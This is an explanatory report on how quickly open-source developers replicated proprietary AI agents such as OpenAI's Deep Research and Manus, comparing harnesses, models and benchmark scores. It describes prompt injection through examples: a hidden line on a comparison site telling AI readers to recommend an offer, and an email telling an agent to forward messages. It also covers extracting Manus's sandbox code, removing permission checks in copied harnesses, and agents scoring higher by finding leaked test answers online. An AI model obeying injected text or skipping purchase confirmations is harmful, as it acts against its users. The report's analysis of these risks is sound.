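# Rapid open-source replication of proprietary AI agent products

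## What is an agent product, and what does it mean to copy one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching the web, clicking through a site or running code. Companies sell agents as products. Open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use and change, often respond to a launch by building a working copy. One team copied Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for writing research reports, in 24 hours. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own machine, came before the companies' versions.

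The copies matter to anyone who wants to limit what agents do, because a company can require its own agent to ask before spending money but can't require this of an agent somebody else builds. How much this weakens the company's rule depends on what a copy reproduces, and therefore on what an agent product consists of.

### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) distinguishes assistants, which respond to specific questions, from agents, which pursue a goal with little human input. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three home insurance offers and recommend one. The language model at the centre of the agent takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text, so it cannot open a web page by itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, handles everything else by providing tools, memory, a loop of steps and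 permissions.

The harness first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the insurance task, the first reply is a request to open the first insurer's page. The harness fetches the page, adds its text to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The page gives the premium but not the excess, which is the part of any claim that the customer pays, so the next reply is a request for the policy document. Further rounds cover the other two insurers and perhaps run a few lines of code to make monthly and yearly prices comparable. When a reply contains a recommendation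 and no tool request, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

An agent can also stop midway to ask the user a question. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap and may ask whether to look up the company's policy before trying again. The insurance agent might likewise ask whether the user wants a bicycle covered away from home.

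A bare version of this loop is a short program. Keeping it going through a long task is harder because Codex resends the history with every call, so the total text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), the last prompt of a 20-step task is 40,000 tokens long, and all 20 prompts together total 420,000. The two remedies Bolin describes are to reuse earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, and to replace a long history with a condensed one before it overflows the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call.

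### The parts of a product

An agent product can be divided into the model, the harness (including tools), the safeguards and the hosted service. This division is better for working out what an outsider can copy than Anthropic's, which splits an agent into model, harness, tools and environment and suits someone who has to secure one.

The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, fixed by training. Dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, run on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Outsiders can pay to use that model but cannot download it.

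Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, divides the harness into eight layers, from the choice of model at the bottom to the user's controls at the top, with tools, memory, loop control and permission checks in between. A harness can change what a model can do. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, run in an iterative loop, improved from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of programming problems and overtook the stronger GPT-4 running without a loop. Both models are long obsolete, and agents now attempt far harder work, but the result explains why someone copying an agent product would rebuild the harness instead of using an existing chatbot.

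Safeguards are limits that a developer builds into different parts of a product. For example, refusals usually come from the model's training, confirmations before a purchase from the harness, and session monitoring from the company's servers.

Several safeguards are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that someone has placed in a web page, email or file and wrongly obeys it as an instruction. This can happen because the loop puts the insurer's page in the same prompt as the user's request. A dishonest comparison site could hide a line telling any AI reader to recommend the third offer and submit the application at once, and a vulnerable model may comply. Anthropic gives the example of an email that contains an instruction to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an attacker.

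The effect of a safeguard in the harness is clearest when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex ran with full access to the computer, and in 5.83% when Codex ran in a mode that reviews requests automatically. The gap between the two settings is more reliable than the exact figures, because Anthropic paid for a test of a competitor's product and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards.

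The hosted service is everything a company runs or arranges around the software: accounts, computers, contracts with other businesses, and customers. A developer who reproduces the code of Dots gets none of these. Each Dot has its own cloud computer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that Dots began with Pro subscribers because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would show how people use it. OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet, which lets Dots pay for things, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

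### Three grades of copy

A copy is an open-source agent built to do what a proprietary agent product does. Copies vary in how much of the original they reproduce.

An interface copy imitates what the user sees, such as the chat box, the panel showing the agent's steps, and the formatted report at the end. The software underneath may do little more than run one search and call a model once. In a short demonstration video, the copy can look the same as the original, which is a reason to be careful with claims that someone has "cloned" a product over a weekend.

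A harness copy rebuilds the software around the model, including the loop, tools and memory, but sends its prompts to a proprietary model and pays for each call. Many harnesses make this easy by letting users choose the model in a setting. Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, connects to different language models, according to Turing Post's comparison of computer-operating agents. The model's provider keeps some control over a harness copy because every step of a task passes through its servers, and it can refuse a request or close an account.

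A fully open copy runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and needs nothing from a proprietary developer. It still needs hardware, though not always much. For example, Turing Post lists AgentCPM-GUI, an open-source model with eight billion parameters that runs on an Android phone and operates its apps by reading screenshots, tapping and typing, without needing a company's server.

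A harness copy and a fully open copy may differ only by a line in a settings file. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version, for example, and Bolin explains that a user can connect it to any service that accepts requests in the same format. The same program can therefore run with or without OpenAI's model. It may perform much worse without OpenAI's model, so a claim that an open copy "matches" a product means little unless the reader knows which model the copy was running.

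Companies' own products can also be partly open and partly closed. Liu classes Codex as closed, which fits its model and cloud service better than its published harness. Amazon offers the developer toolkit for its browser agent, Nova Act, under an open-source licence but keeps the hosted service proprietary.

### Open source and open weights

The phrase "open source" is confusing here because it comes from ordinary software. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, traces it to the free software movement of the 1980s and 1990s, whose founders held that users should be free to run a program, study and modify it, and share both the original and their modified versions. All of that requires the source code, the instructions that programmers write. A harness is ordinary software, so the original meaning still applies. Anyone who has the code can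 read how the agent asks for permission and can delete the lines that make it ask.

A model's behaviour, by contrast, lies in weights that nobody wrote by hand, and a programmer learns very little from reading them. The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software. When it turned to AI, it found that nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system would be, according to the FAQ to its *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. It eventually called for the weights, the code used in training, and the training data, or a full description of the data where the law prevents their release.

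Hardly any well-known model meets that standard, and most of what the press calls open-source AI is open-weight AI. Meta's LLaMA, an early large release in February 2023, came with its weights and the code to run it, but under a licence the Initiative did not accept as open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

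The missing data are a serious loss for a researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, but they matter much less to a copier. Downloaded weights are enough to run an agent and to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. A copier does need to distinguish an agent's code from its model, because an agent whose harness has the most permissive licence available may still stop working if a proprietary developer withdraws the model behind it.

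### Asking first, and holding back

An autonomous feature lets an agent act without asking a person first, or act for longer before it asks. Most products now offer a range of autonomy levels. At the cautious end, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the "Always ask" setting, under which ChatGPT requests approval before reading or changing anything in a connected app. With this setting, the insurance agent would stop for approval before opening the user's email to find the three offers, and again before replying to an insurer.

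A middle setting lets the agent read, compare and fill in forms unprompted, but brings the user back for the payment. In ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

The most permissive settings let an agent act without ever asking the user. ChatGPT has an "Allow all actions" option for some individual apps, which OpenAI labels as elevated risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a command-line option that turns off all permission prompts. The option's name begins with "dangerously", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it unsafe in most situations.

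The number of approval prompts a product shows is a poor measure of its developer's caution, because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for its own feature, but the difference is still very large. In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so Claude Code now asks for approval much less often. Auto mode is therefore both a safeguard and a feature that gives the agent more autonomy.

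Unilateral restraint is one developer's choice to delay, limit or withhold a feature without any agreement that others will do the same. Wallet is a current example, although OpenAI does not describe it that way. According to Steele, OpenAI expects that users will eventually let their agents make purchases on their own, within limits on spending, category or period that they approve in advance. For now it requires the check every time, so its customers do not yet have an OpenAI agent that shops without them. Caution may not be the only motive. The card networks may have wanted the check too, and the slow release of Dots had as much to do with scarce computing power as with learning how people use them.

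Someone other than OpenAI might offer users an agent that can make payments without a fingerprint check. A developer who rebuilds the harness can give the agent a stored card number and leave out the check, and OpenAI's promises don't bind that developer. If such a copy appears within days, what does OpenAI, or any developer in its position, achieve by withholding the feature?

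## How fast was OpenAI's Deep Research copied, and how well?

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025. The user asks a question, and the agent spends five to 30 minutes searching the web, reading pages and writing a report with citations. Two days later Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and code, published an open-source version that it said it had built in 24 hours. This copy is easier to judge than most because both companies reported a score on the same test.

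### Research agents before and after the launch

Open-source developers had been building research agents for almost two years when OpenAI released Deep Research. The repository for Elovic's *gpt-researcher* (2023) dates from 12 May 2023. Elovic, a programmer, had been trying out AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that drew up its own tasks and worked through them. In *How we built GPT Researcher*, Elovic recalls that AutoGPT planned research well but usually fell into endless loops, needed a person's help at almost every step and kept losing track of its progress. Elovic built *gpt-researcher* as a replacement that did only online research, and released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code.

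Google released a product called Deep Research in December 2024, according to its *Deep Research* page, two months before OpenAI released an agent with the same name and much the same function. Google's launch seems to have prompted few open-source developers to copy it. In the week of OpenAI's launch, Gulati (2025) wrote in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher* that Google's had drawn no significant attempts at replication. This is one developer's recollection and not a count, but it contrasts clearly with the open-source releases in the weeks after OpenAI's launch.

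*A Practical Guide to Implementing DeepSearch/DeepResearch* (Xiao, 2025) lists those releases by date. Jina AI, the search company where Xiao works, published its open-source node-deepresearch on 2 February, the same day as OpenAI's release. Hugging Face followed on 4 February. Perplexity released a proprietary research agent on 15 February, and xAI did so on 17 February. By 20 February, *The Agent Deep Dive* (Jannik, 2025) had analysed another open version, by David Zhang, and compared it with the commercial products.

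Jina AI's agent appeared on the same day as Deep Research, but its history began in the summer of 2024, when the company built a system that wrote long reports. Jina shelved that system because the reports were mediocre, repetitive and full of invented facts. The 2025 version is simpler and is built around a loop in which the model searches, reads and reasons until it accepts an answer or uses up its token budget. When the model identifies missing information, it adds a sub-question to a queue and puts the user's original question at the back, so that the search always returns to that question.

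Xiao attributes the rush to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and had become good and familiar. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025. Users got used to waiting for a better answer. If Xiao is right, some of the February agents would have appeared even without OpenAI's launch.

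### What Hugging Face built in 24 hours

Hugging Face already had its own library for building agents, smolagents, and it took the web browser for its copy of Deep Research from AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source agent framework. The 24 hours it spent on the copy must have gone largely into combining existing parts.

The result has two agents, a manager that plans the work and a searcher that operates the browser. Gulati asked them for the zip codes of places where the US Geological Survey had found the fish that *Finding Nemo* made popular as a pet living as a non-native species before 2020. The manager planned to identify the species, send the searcher for the survey's records, list the places, look up their zip codes and check the format. The searcher could search the web, open and scroll through pages, look for a word on a page and fetch archived versions, and a separate tool turned PDFs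 and other files into text. The agents returned the correct answer, 34689, after two minutes and 24 seconds, and the run cost about six cents.

Deep Research was then available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. That price isn't directly comparable with the copy's low price, because a question with a one-line answer takes far less work than a full report.

The manager writes its actions as computer code. In most harnesses, the model writes a separate request for each tool call, in a fixed format. A task with four lines of enquiry and five steps in each would take 20 requests, but a model that writes code can put them all in one short program. Hugging Face relied on earlier research in which agents that acted through code needed 30% fewer steps. Each step is a call to the model, so the cost falls by roughly the same proportion. Code also lets the agent store an image or a file under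 a name and reuse it several steps later.

For its published score, Hugging Face ran its agent on o1, a model that OpenAI sold to developers. The agent was therefore a harness copy, and OpenAI charged for every step it took. Gulati used o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and needed accounts with OpenAI, Hugging Face and SerpAPI, a paid service that returns Google's search results.

### A gap of 12 points

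OpenAI and Hugging Face both tested their agents on GAIA, a public set of real-world questions at three levels of difficulty. Answering them takes some mixture of reasoning, web browsing, tool use and reading images or files. Hugging Face's copy got 55.15% right, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Go Deep* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports 67.36% for the original. When OpenAI had its agent answer each question 64 times and combined the answers, the score rose to 72.57%.

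The copy thus gave about four right answers for every five from the original. Tom's Guide, in *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*, wrongly reported that the copy had already matched OpenAI's benchmark performance, when it had scored 12 points lower.

Most obviously, the copy lacked Deep Research's model, a version of o3 that outsiders could not yet buy. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks were hard browsing and reasoning problems, from which the model learned to plan a search, back out of dead ends and change course when it found something unexpected. *Agents Go Deep* notes that Hugging Face's project did not include this training.

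Lack of access to o3 may not explain the whole 12-point gap, because GAIA compares whole systems and the harnesses differed too. For example, the copy's browser handled only text, while OpenAI's agent could also interpret images. OpenAI's own table gives 63.64% as the best earlier score on GAIA, within four points of Deep Research, and the system that achieved it presumably did not use o3, which was then unreleased. With more work on the harness, the copy might have closed much of the gap using models then on sale. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because Hugging Face used GAIA's validation questions and OpenAI did not specify which questions it used.

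GAIA also doesn't test the reports that people wanted Deep Research for, because it checks only short answers. An agent could find the right zip code and still write a disorganized, badly sourced report, and in February 2025 neither company published a score that would show whether the copy had this problem.

### Doing without OpenAI's model

Replacing o1 with an open-weight model would have made the copy fully open, but probably less accurate.

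*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) tested how well different models run a search. It started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are deliberately hard to find, and kept the 830 for which human checkers could confirm the evidence. It replaced the live web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents. Every model searched this library with the same tool, so differences in score came from the models and not the search engine.

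With the best search tool, OpenAI's o3 answered 63.49% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B, a popular open-weight model from Alibaba, answered 10.36%. It answered 83.25% when Chen and colleagues gave it the right documents, so poor reading did not cause the low score. When it had to search for itself, it averaged less than one search per question, although it was instructed to use the tool. o3 averaged about 24. Search-R1, a model of the same size trained specifically to search, averaged fewer than two searches and also scored 10.36%.

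One open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, did much better. It reached 42.89%, ahead of Anthropic's proprietary Claude Opus 4 at 36.14%, and searched 18 times per question. At its lowest reasoning effort, it searched about twice per question and fell to 24.94%. So in the summer of 2025, a fully open research agent could be 21 to 53 points behind one running on o3, depending on which open model it used. A good part of the difference came from how persistently the model searched, which training can improve.

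### Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST

Alibaba supplied some of that training itself. Its Tongyi DeepResearch, released in 2025, is an open-weight model of about 30 billion parameters made for research tasks. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime* that it reached the top of Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models. The model's technical report dates from October 2025, less than nine months after OpenAI's launch.

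In May 2026, a team from Ohio State University and Amazon went further and published a family of research models with the training data and scripts (Xie, Lin and colleagues, *QUEST*). The team also collected scores for Tongyi DeepResearch and OpenAI's product. All figures are percentages.

| Test | OpenAI's Deep Research | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 51.5 | 43.4 | 45.5, or 64.6 with restarts |
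| Mind2Web 2 (answers with checkable citations) | 28.0 | 16.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (long reports) | 47.0 | 40.5 | 48.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 26.6 | 32.9 | 37.2 |
| GAIA | 67.4 | 70.9 | 80.8 |

Tongyi DeepResearch scored higher than OpenAI's Deep Research on two of five tests, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, but those scores may not be comparable. The open models answered only the text-only questions in these two tests, while OpenAI's figures appear to cover the full sets, including questions with images. On the other three tests, Tongyi DeepResearch trailed by six to 12 points. The claim of a nine-month lag is therefore defensible only for text questions with short answers.

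QUEST-35B has a better claim to have matched Deep Research. Fifteen months after Deep Research launched, QUEST-35B beat it by 2.7 points on Mind2Web 2 and 1.2 points on DeepResearch Bench, which did not have this problem. These margins are small, and Xie and colleagues were testing their own model. The lags are upper limits because they run to the date somebody published a score, and another open system may have matched Deep Research earlier without anyone measuring it.

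QUEST's BrowseComp score depends on what the harness does when the context window fills up. Normally the harness condenses the history into a summary that sorts claims into trusted, untrusted and uncertain ones, and QUEST scored 45.5% this way. When the harness discarded the history and let the model start again, it scored 64.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%, so QUEST beat it only with the second method.

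QUEST's training shows what Hugging Face had left out. The researchers began with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and first gave it practice in summarising long histories and picking out the relevant parts of web pages. Next it learned to imitate about 24,000 recorded research sessions by Tongyi DeepResearch. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted about 1,100 tasks and received a reward for each answer:

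R = 0.75 × s_rubric + 0.25 × s_fact × s_rubric

Here s_rubric is the answer's score on a checklist written for that task, and s_fact is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to, excluding citations the checker could not judge. Both range from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.8 on the checklist gets a reward of 0.8 if all its citations hold up and 0.7 if half of them fail. An answer that scores 0 on the checklist gets no reward, however good its sources, so the model can't earn rewards through good citations alone.

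QUEST relied on proprietary models at nearly every stage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote programs to mark the answers. During the tests, QUEST also called OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to summarise the pages it opened and to condense its history. Anyone can download QUEST's weights, but the agent that achieved these scores was not a fully open copy. A user could replace GPT-5-mini with an open-weight model, but how much accuracy this would lose is unknown.

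Still, the large gap of 2025 had closed on BrowseComp-Plus, the test that exposed it. QUEST-35B scored 61.0% with its summaries and 69.5% with restarts, against o3's 63.49% nine months earlier. Qwen3-32B, which is about the same size as QUEST-35B, had scored 10.36%. Proprietary models had also improved, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 83.0% in the same comparison.

### Test answers on the open web

Some of these scores are too high, because an agent with web access can come across the answers. OpenAI found at the launch of Deep Research that people had posted GAIA's answers widely online, and it blocked several websites before running the test. An agent whose developers didn't block such sites could score well by finding the answers there.

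In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how finding test material online affected agents' performance on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi DeepResearch because all its searches and page visits can be inspected. They distinguished between pages that only belong to a test's website, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. Only pages with the answer helped consistently. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the agent had the right answer in 7.69% of cases just before it found a leaked answer and in 89.74% one turn later.

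Wang and colleagues estimate that finding test-related pages raised the agent's score by up to 4 percentage points. On 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the agent scored 24.83% overall and 20.78% on the questions for which its searches found no such pages. The estimate assumes that the two groups of questions were equally hard, which is uncertain. Proprietary agents have the same weakness. Google's Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, though it scored 97% on them even without searching.

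A four-point effect from leaked answers is too small to explain the 12-point gap between Hugging Face's copy and the original. It could explain Tongyi DeepResearch's 3.5-point lead on GAIA if leaks are as common there as in medical exams, but this is a guess because Wang and colleagues did not test GAIA or BrowseComp. BrowseComp-Plus is less vulnerable to leaks because agents can search only a fixed set of documents and can't look up an answer key elsewhere.

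### An open harness beats o3 Deep Research

The most favourable result for open agents comes from *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), which measures how much of a subject a research report covers. For each topic, the researchers built a tree of related facts by following links up to three steps out from Wikipedia articles. The agent sees only a research request, and a language model checks its report against hundreds of facts from the tree. Breadth (B) measures how many of the main branches the report covers, depth (D) measures how far it follows them, and the overall score is √(B × D). A report with a breadth of 36 and a depth of 64 scores 48, slightly less than the plain average of 50, because neglecting either one lowers the score.

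Huang and colleagues also ran 24 of the benchmark's 144 cases on Open Deep Research, a harness from the software company LangChain that shares its name with Hugging Face's agent. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, it scored 57.11%, while o3 Deep Research scored 52.15% on the same cases. Both the model and the harness were open, but the searches went through an outside service, Tavily, which Elovic also created.

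The harness accounts for much of the result. In a plainer harness that Huang and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45.43%, nearly 12 points lower than in LangChain's. LangChain's harness made about 134 searches per case, compared with about ten for the plainer one. The plainer harness could also read only a stored copy of Wikipedia, so the gap reflects more than the number of searches.

Length may also have helped the open agent, since a longer report has more room for facts. Its reports averaged 7,130 words, compared with 5,344 for o3 Deep Research. When Huang and colleagues limited DeepSeek V4 Flash to about 1,200 words in the plain harness, its score fell by five points. But length can't fully explain the scores, because Perplexity's agent scored only 47.14% on these cases, even though its reports averaged almost 9,000 words across the full benchmark. The scoring also gives credit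 for the facts a report includes without deducting anything for false statements, and the five-point lead is based on only 24 cases.

By the time of this test, OpenAI's product was 20 months old, and OpenAI was already running its Dots on GPT-6 Astra. Huang and colleagues did not test that model, but they did test Claude Opus 5, which scored 58.70% on the same 24 cases using only its built-in web search.

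## How fast were Manus and the computer-operating agents copied?

Manus, a general-purpose agent that builds websites, plans trips and analyses shares, launched on 6 March 2025, a month after OpenAI's Deep Research. A group of open-source developers said they built their own version of it in three hours. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard were harder to copy. An open-source harness caught up with OpenAI's Operator within seven weeks by calling another company's model, but a fully open copy took almost seven months.

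### What Manus consisted of

Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, offered Manus as an agent that could finish a whole job from a short instruction. Manus responded to a request about Tesla's shares by building an interactive dashboard and publishing it at a public web address, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025). One user told Fortune (2025) that Manus writes a task list, works through it step by step, fixes problems and asks questions when it needs new instructions. Other users found it slow, caught factual mistakes or saw it crash before it finished.

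Only people with an invitation code could use Manus. Sellers reportedly offered codes for 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $14,000, although ChinaTalk's *Manus* (2025) questions whether anyone paid that much. The company seems to have limited access because it was short of computing power, not because it thought Manus was dangerous. Zhang Tao, a product partner there, said the infrastructure was meant only for demonstrations.

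Outsiders learned within days how Manus worked. By 10 March, a user on X had obtained code from its sandbox, the isolated computer where it carries out tasks, by asking Manus for it. The user concluded that Manus ran on Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source browser agent. Yichao Ji, Manus's chief scientist, confirmed that the product used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the company's own fine-tuned versions of several Alibaba Qwen models. Ji also said that users talk only to an executor agent, while other agents plan the work and supply knowledge, which helps keep prompts short.

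Manus was largely a harness around other companies' models. Anthropic sold the same Claude model to any developer, so someone copying Manus could start with much the same model. Hugging Face did not have this advantage when it copied Deep Research, because OpenAI had not yet released o3.

### OpenManus

Members of MetaGPT, an open-source agent project, developed OpenManus. On the page that introduces their code, *OpenManus*, Liang, Xiang and colleagues promise an agent that needs no invitation code and say they launched the prototype within three hours. An earlier version of the page, preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms, says they "built it within 3 hours". The three hours therefore seem to be the time spent building the prototype, and may not be the delay after Manus's launch.

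Users install OpenManus, enter a key for a model provider and type a request at the command line. The example settings name OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenManus is a harness copy because it relies on an outside model, and its developers did not write the whole harness in those three hours. They credit Browser Use, which Manus also used, and the demonstration code that Anthropic had published for its computer-operating agent.

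RepoPilot's *Onboarding* (2026), an automated summary, lists what the code contained by June 2026: a planning component, separate agents for browsing, programming and data analysis, and a link to an outside sandbox service. The prototype probably had much less, since its developers called it "a simple implementation". They left out Manus's fine-tuned Qwen models and its hosted service, so users had to run the program on their own computers and pay the model provider. They also announced a separate project with researchers at the University of Illinois to train models for this kind of work.

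Liang and colleagues report no test scores, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of OpenManus with Manus. Few people had the access to make one in March 2025. Butterfly Effect reported that Manus beat Deep Research on GAIA, the question set Hugging Face had used to test its copy of Deep Research, but it released no code, weights or detailed paper that would have let others check this. The three-hour figure is good evidence that developers can assemble a harness like this very quickly, but it doesn't show that the result worked as well as Manus.

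### Stars and test scores

Reports of OpenManus's success usually cited its stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. A star is a bookmark that any user can add with one click, without downloading or running anything. OpenManus collected 33,000 stars in under ten days, according to Thompson's *OpenManus Achieves 33,000 GitHub Stars in Under 10 Days* (2025). That is more than half of the 59,000 it had in November 2026. In one week that month, it gained 64 stars while its developers added no code, according to Star History's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus*.

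On the day Manus launched, another developer had created a separate project to replicate it, also called OpenManus. By June 2025 it had 646 stars, according to Ecosyste.ms, while the MetaGPT group's version had about 47,000. Nobody had shown that the more popular version worked better. When GitHub's experts ranked new projects for *From MCP to multi-agents* (2025), they considered stars along with how many people had made their own copies of the code, how much traffic a project drew and how quickly it gained contributors.

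*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports that OWL, a general-purpose agent from the open-source group CAMEL-AI, scored 58.18% on GAIA's validation questions. Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research scored 55.15%, a difference of five questions out of 165. The paper's own agent, OpenHands-Versa, reached 64.24% using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Open-source developers were building capable general agents in the months around Manus's launch, but without a reliable score for Manus, nobody can say how close they came to it.

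Even these scores may be somewhat too high. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports that JoyAgent, a later general-purpose agent, scored 75.2% on GAIA's validation set in October 2025 but 67.1% on the test set, whose answers GAIA's organisers keep private. Anyone comparing an open agent's validation score with a proprietary product's test score could mistake an eight-point difference between question sets for progress.

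### Agents that operate a screen

An agent such as OWL can do much of its work by fetching pages and running code, whereas a computer-operating agent uses the same windows, menus and buttons as a person. It runs in the usual loop, but the harness sends the model a new screenshot at each step, and the model replies with an action such as clicking a point, typing text or scrolling. The agent can therefore use ordinary programs that have no built-in connection for it.

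Anthropic released the first well-known computer-operating agent, Claude's computer use, in October 2024 (the tracking site gentic.news gives the same date). OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which worked in a web browser and was at first available only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) compares Operator with Anthropic's agent.

OpenAI published results from ten attempts by Operator at each of several tasks. Operator made a shopping list in the task manager Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three. It found a London concert hall eight times when the prompt gave exact hours and pointed it to the site's filters, and three times when the prompt didn't. Operator handled most steps unaided but asked for confirmation before sensitive ones.

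Also in January 2025, Tsinghua University and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, released UI-TARS, an open-weight model that takes in screenshots and returns actions. Training a model with 72 billion parameters takes far longer than a few days, so UI-TARS can't have been a response to Operator. Open-source developers did react to proprietary launches, but some had already been working on the same problem.

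### The OSWorld test

Most claims about these agents rest on OSWorld, a test that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, but most developers use only 361 because the other eight need Google Drive. The agent receives an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser and the LibreOffice office suite. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the right state. XLANG Lab's paper *OSWorld* reports that people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model at the time completed 12.24%.

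The tasks are short, with a median of six actions according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group. In a typical one, the agent must fill the background of an image with green and leave the object in front unchanged. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and in a further 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with a script, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is good at using a mouse. Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks contain serious errors. In one, the agent should zoom out of a spreadsheet so that the user can click on the cells, but the grading script accepts any smaller zoom level, even one too small to read.

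OpenAI reported an OSWorld score of 38.1% for its agent at launch, but later tables list 31.4%. In between, XLANG Lab rewrote most of the test's instructions and checking scripts, and it released the new version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. The rewrite probably explains little of the difference, because with a limit of 50 steps, OpenAI's agent scored 32.6% on the original test, according to the score tracker Steel.dev, and 31.3% on the new one.

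OpenAI measured its 38.1% with a different step limit, and it found that its agent did better with more steps. The step limit may be the main reason for the gap, but on the new test, going from 50 to 100 steps made almost no difference. The setup may also have mattered, because OpenAI's sample test prompt includes practical tips and an instruction not to ask for confirmation. An agent that stops to ask a question during an automated test is likely to fail the task. For comparisons with open agents, 31.4% is the better figure because XLANG Lab tested them all on the same version.

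### Open harnesses with proprietary models

Agent S2, an open-source harness from the company Simular, appeared on 12 March 2025, seven weeks after Operator. It scored 34.5% on the original OSWorld with 50 steps, about two points more than OpenAI's agent at the same limit. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet planned the work and chose the actions. UI-TARS located the targets of those actions, such as buttons, in the screenshot. A small OpenAI model retrieved notes from earlier tasks.

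Agent S2 caught up quickly because it used a newer proprietary model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made it dependent on Anthropic. Anthropic has since retired that model, so anyone who wants to run Agent S2 today has to substitute another. The UI-TARS weights are still available.

Later versions show how much a harness can add. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% on its own in July 2025. In Simular's next harness, Agent S2.5, the same model scored 56.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best model on its own at that time, scored 43.9%.

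In October 2025, Agent S3 scored 62.6% with GPT-5, and 69.9% when it made ten attempts at each task and picked the best one, which multiplies the cost. By December, it had reached 72.6% with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 together, about the same score as the people in the original study. Open harnesses therefore matched or beat proprietary products for most of 2025, but they depended on OpenAI and Anthropic continuing to sell access to their models.

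### How OpenCUA was built

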